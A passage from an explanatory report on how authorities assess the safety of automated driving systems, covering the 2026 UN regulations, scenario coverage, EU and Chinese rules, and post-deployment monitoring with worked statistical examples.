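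Drivers also react at different speeds. De Gelder and Op den Camp simulate the human driver many times with random variation to estimate the probability that each cut-in ends in a collision. They propose either estimating how often the human avoids a collision across the whole scenario type, or finding the parameter values for which the human avoids one with at least a chosen probability. The second method is closer to the UN rule but requires another threshold. For example, if attentive drivers avoid a collision in six out of ten cut-ins at 9 metres, someone still has to decide whether a collision at that distance counts as preventable.

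The foreseeable range depends on the rarest recorded cases. Kernel density estimation, one of the two proposed methods, places a small bell curve over each recorded value and adds the curves together. It assumes no particular shape for the distribution, but the width of the bell curves affects the result. The other method fits a standard curve only to the most extreme values, much as the near-miss method in the last section does.

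The method makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't settle what *ε* should be. The threshold also applies to each scenario type separately. If *ε* is once in 10,000 hours and a catalogue has 67 types, a vehicle could meet an "unforeseeable" scenario of some kind about once every 150 hours, and its ADS could fail in every such scenario and still comply.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for ADS. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), although countries from other continents take part.

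Two texts exist because countries have joined two different agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. According to the United Nations (2026), it is due to take effect in January 2027, except in countries that object or give notice that they won't apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct legal force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each participating country, including the United States, is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of such a text into its own law. A country that decides it can't must explain why.

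An ADS must at least match a competent and careful human driver and be free of unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers combine several methods of comparing an ADS with that driver and take national differences into account. A manufacturer could therefore use a model like NIEON, compare crash rates, or do both.

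UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation, requires four things of manufacturers:

- a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and dealing with hazards
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the ADS can safely perform the whole driving task
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go into use

According to UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

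### "Reasonable coverage" without a number

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of Regulation 185 on scenarios. Manufacturers must explain how they identify normal, critical and failure situations from data, expert knowledge and random generation. They must then select scenarios that cover what is reasonably foreseeable, including some where the ADS has to hand over or stop. The safety case must show "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries" and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind that judgement.

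None of the quoted paragraphs sets a coverage percentage or a maximum failure rate. The manufacturer chooses the measure and the target, and the authority decides whether the result is reasonable. The manufacturer also declares the ODD, so it has a large influence on both the numerator and the denominator of its coverage figure. The rules contain numbers for narrower matters. In May 2026, for example, UNECE proposed a deceleration of 4 m/s² in one of the annexes, and video recording from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after.

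Under the regulation, assessors are to consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests, so driving on real roads clearly counts as evidence. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, quotes this provision but overstates the change when it writes that "miles driven is not evidence". A bare total of miles would not be enough, though, because it doesn't show which conditions the vehicle met.

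Guidance on how to apply these paragraphs is still in preparation. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposes judging coverage by the operating environment, the ADS's behaviours, the scenario types and compliance with traffic rules, and notes that none of these is enough alone. Under this proposal, a manufacturer that reported 100 per cent coverage of road types would still have to address the other measures.

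In a companion proposal, the European Commission encourages manufacturers to justify which scenarios they choose and how many, but it removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Leaving out a fixed number makes sense when ODDs differ so much, but the statistics still apply. If a manufacturer tests a handover with 50 people and all of them take over in time, up to 6 per cent of users could still fail to, and an authority needs to know that before it calls the test sufficient.

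### What the authority checks

Authorities can also run their own confirmatory tests. According to the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), another proposal for the guidance, assessors may choose scenarios with the manufacturer's safety claims in mind. The tests can be inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. They can also be virtual, within the limits of the simulation tools. The draft guidance includes a framework for judging the credibility of those tools.

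Confirmatory tests can expose a badly wrong safety case but can't measure a low failure rate. Suppose an assessor draws 20 scenarios at random from a large pool. If the ADS fails in 10 per cent of the pool, the assessor has an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 1 per cent, the chance is only 18 per cent. An assessor will usually do better by looking for weak points than by drawing scenarios at random.

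SAE's *ADS* (2026) proposes that authorities also be able to name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request further tests. This would be a useful check on completeness, because an assessor who has not spent years working with the manufacturer's catalogue may notice what it leaves out. An authority that had seen another company's vehicles drive into roadworks could ask every later applicant about roadworks.

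According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the guidance is not expected to come to a vote until March 2027, two months after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British document that lists requirements in the regulation with no matching instructions for assessors, and instructions with no matching requirement. Until countries resolve these gaps, two authorities could examine the same safety case and reach different conclusions about whether its coverage is reasonable.

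### The European Union and China

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, an ADS is too complex to be assessed through performance requirements and tests alone. Manufacturers must therefore also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, and they need a safety management system. The UN rules have much the same structure. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published accompanying guidance, with appendices on describing an ODD and on generating scenarios and assessing their coverage.

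However, a note in Annex II of the EU regulation, as published in 2022, gives an indicative acceptable risk of one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it also rules out unreasonable risk. At an average of 30 mph, the figure corresponds to one death per 300 million miles. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence by driving alone, a fleet would have to cover about 900 million miles without a death, more than three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. A manufacturer can use the figure to set targets for its tests, but it will have to rely mainly on argument to support a claim that its vehicles meet it.

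An amendment from March 2026 covers automated valet parking. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU wanted additional safety requirements and validation in selected scenarios before allowing manufacturers to sell vehicles with this feature in unlimited numbers. A fixed set of scenarios is easier to defend for a car park, where vehicles move very slowly, than for a city. The amendment also aligns several definitions with the UN rules.

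China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, from July 2027 for new vehicle types and from July 2028 for all types. China's representative told a UN working group that the national rules build on the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

If the driver doesn't take over from a Level 3 system, the ADS must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. Testers can check this requirement directly, whereas "reasonable coverage" always needs interpretation. But even if the vehicle reaches the roadside in every test, the results show only that it can perform this manoeuvre, and the claim about the rest of the ODD needs other evidence.

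The US federal government has so far relied on voluntary guidance. NHTSA is updating that guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, testing methods and roadworks, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

### Leaving uncertainty until after approval

Eriksson (2026) criticises approval based on a safety case without a failure rate because it leaves the uncertainty to be managed after deployment. Neither the authority nor the manufacturer knows how many people the vehicles will injure, and they find out by observing them in traffic that includes people who never agreed to take part.

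The main argument for the approach is that waiting would not remove the uncertainty. No fleet can drive far enough before launch to establish the rate of fatal crashes, and some hazards appear only when many vehicles are on the road. If the ADS is safer than human drivers, every year of delay also means more deaths. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, takes a middle position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). It welcomed the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, but not as "definitive validation of this technology".

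A gradual launch limits harm, but it also gives the manufacturer less to learn from. Suppose every test missed a fault that causes a serious crash once in a million hours of driving. A hundred cars driving ten hours a day each would have one such crash in nearly three years, on average. If the manufacturer takes a first year without such a crash as proof of safety and expands to 10,000 cars, there will be one every ten days on average.

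Monitoring can give an earlier warning if the fault also causes near misses. If there were 100 near misses for every crash, the fleet of a hundred cars would record one near miss every ten days. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a study of such warning signs, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. It used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. If researchers compared a random crash with a random stretch of normal driving, using only the distance to the vehicle ahead, they would correctly rank the crash as more dangerous in 88 per cent of cases. Using time to collision, they would do so in 83 per cent.

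These are useful signals, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms would still be false. The data also come from human drivers, whose crashes may give more warning than those of an ADS.

The manufacturer then has to find the cause, which may be harder for new kinds of ADS. Some developers now use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from camera images to steering. Japan has asked the UN group to consider whether these systems need separate requirements, because it can be hard to see how they reach a decision or to reproduce a failure. The safety case for such a system is also harder to divide into smaller claims. A developer can't easily show that the system always detects a pedestrian in time if no separate part of it detects pedestrians.

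Approving a system before the uncertainty is resolved is therefore easier to defend when the authority can restrict the ODD quickly, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways before anyone was hurt. It also helps if the manufacturer states in advance, for each judgement in its safety case, what the fleet would record if the judgement were wrong, and commits to a response. The maker of the motorway system, for instance, assumed that owners would take over as reliably as its 200 volunteers. It could promise to disable the feature if more than 1.5 per cent of real handovers fail, and to report the failure rate to the authority every month.
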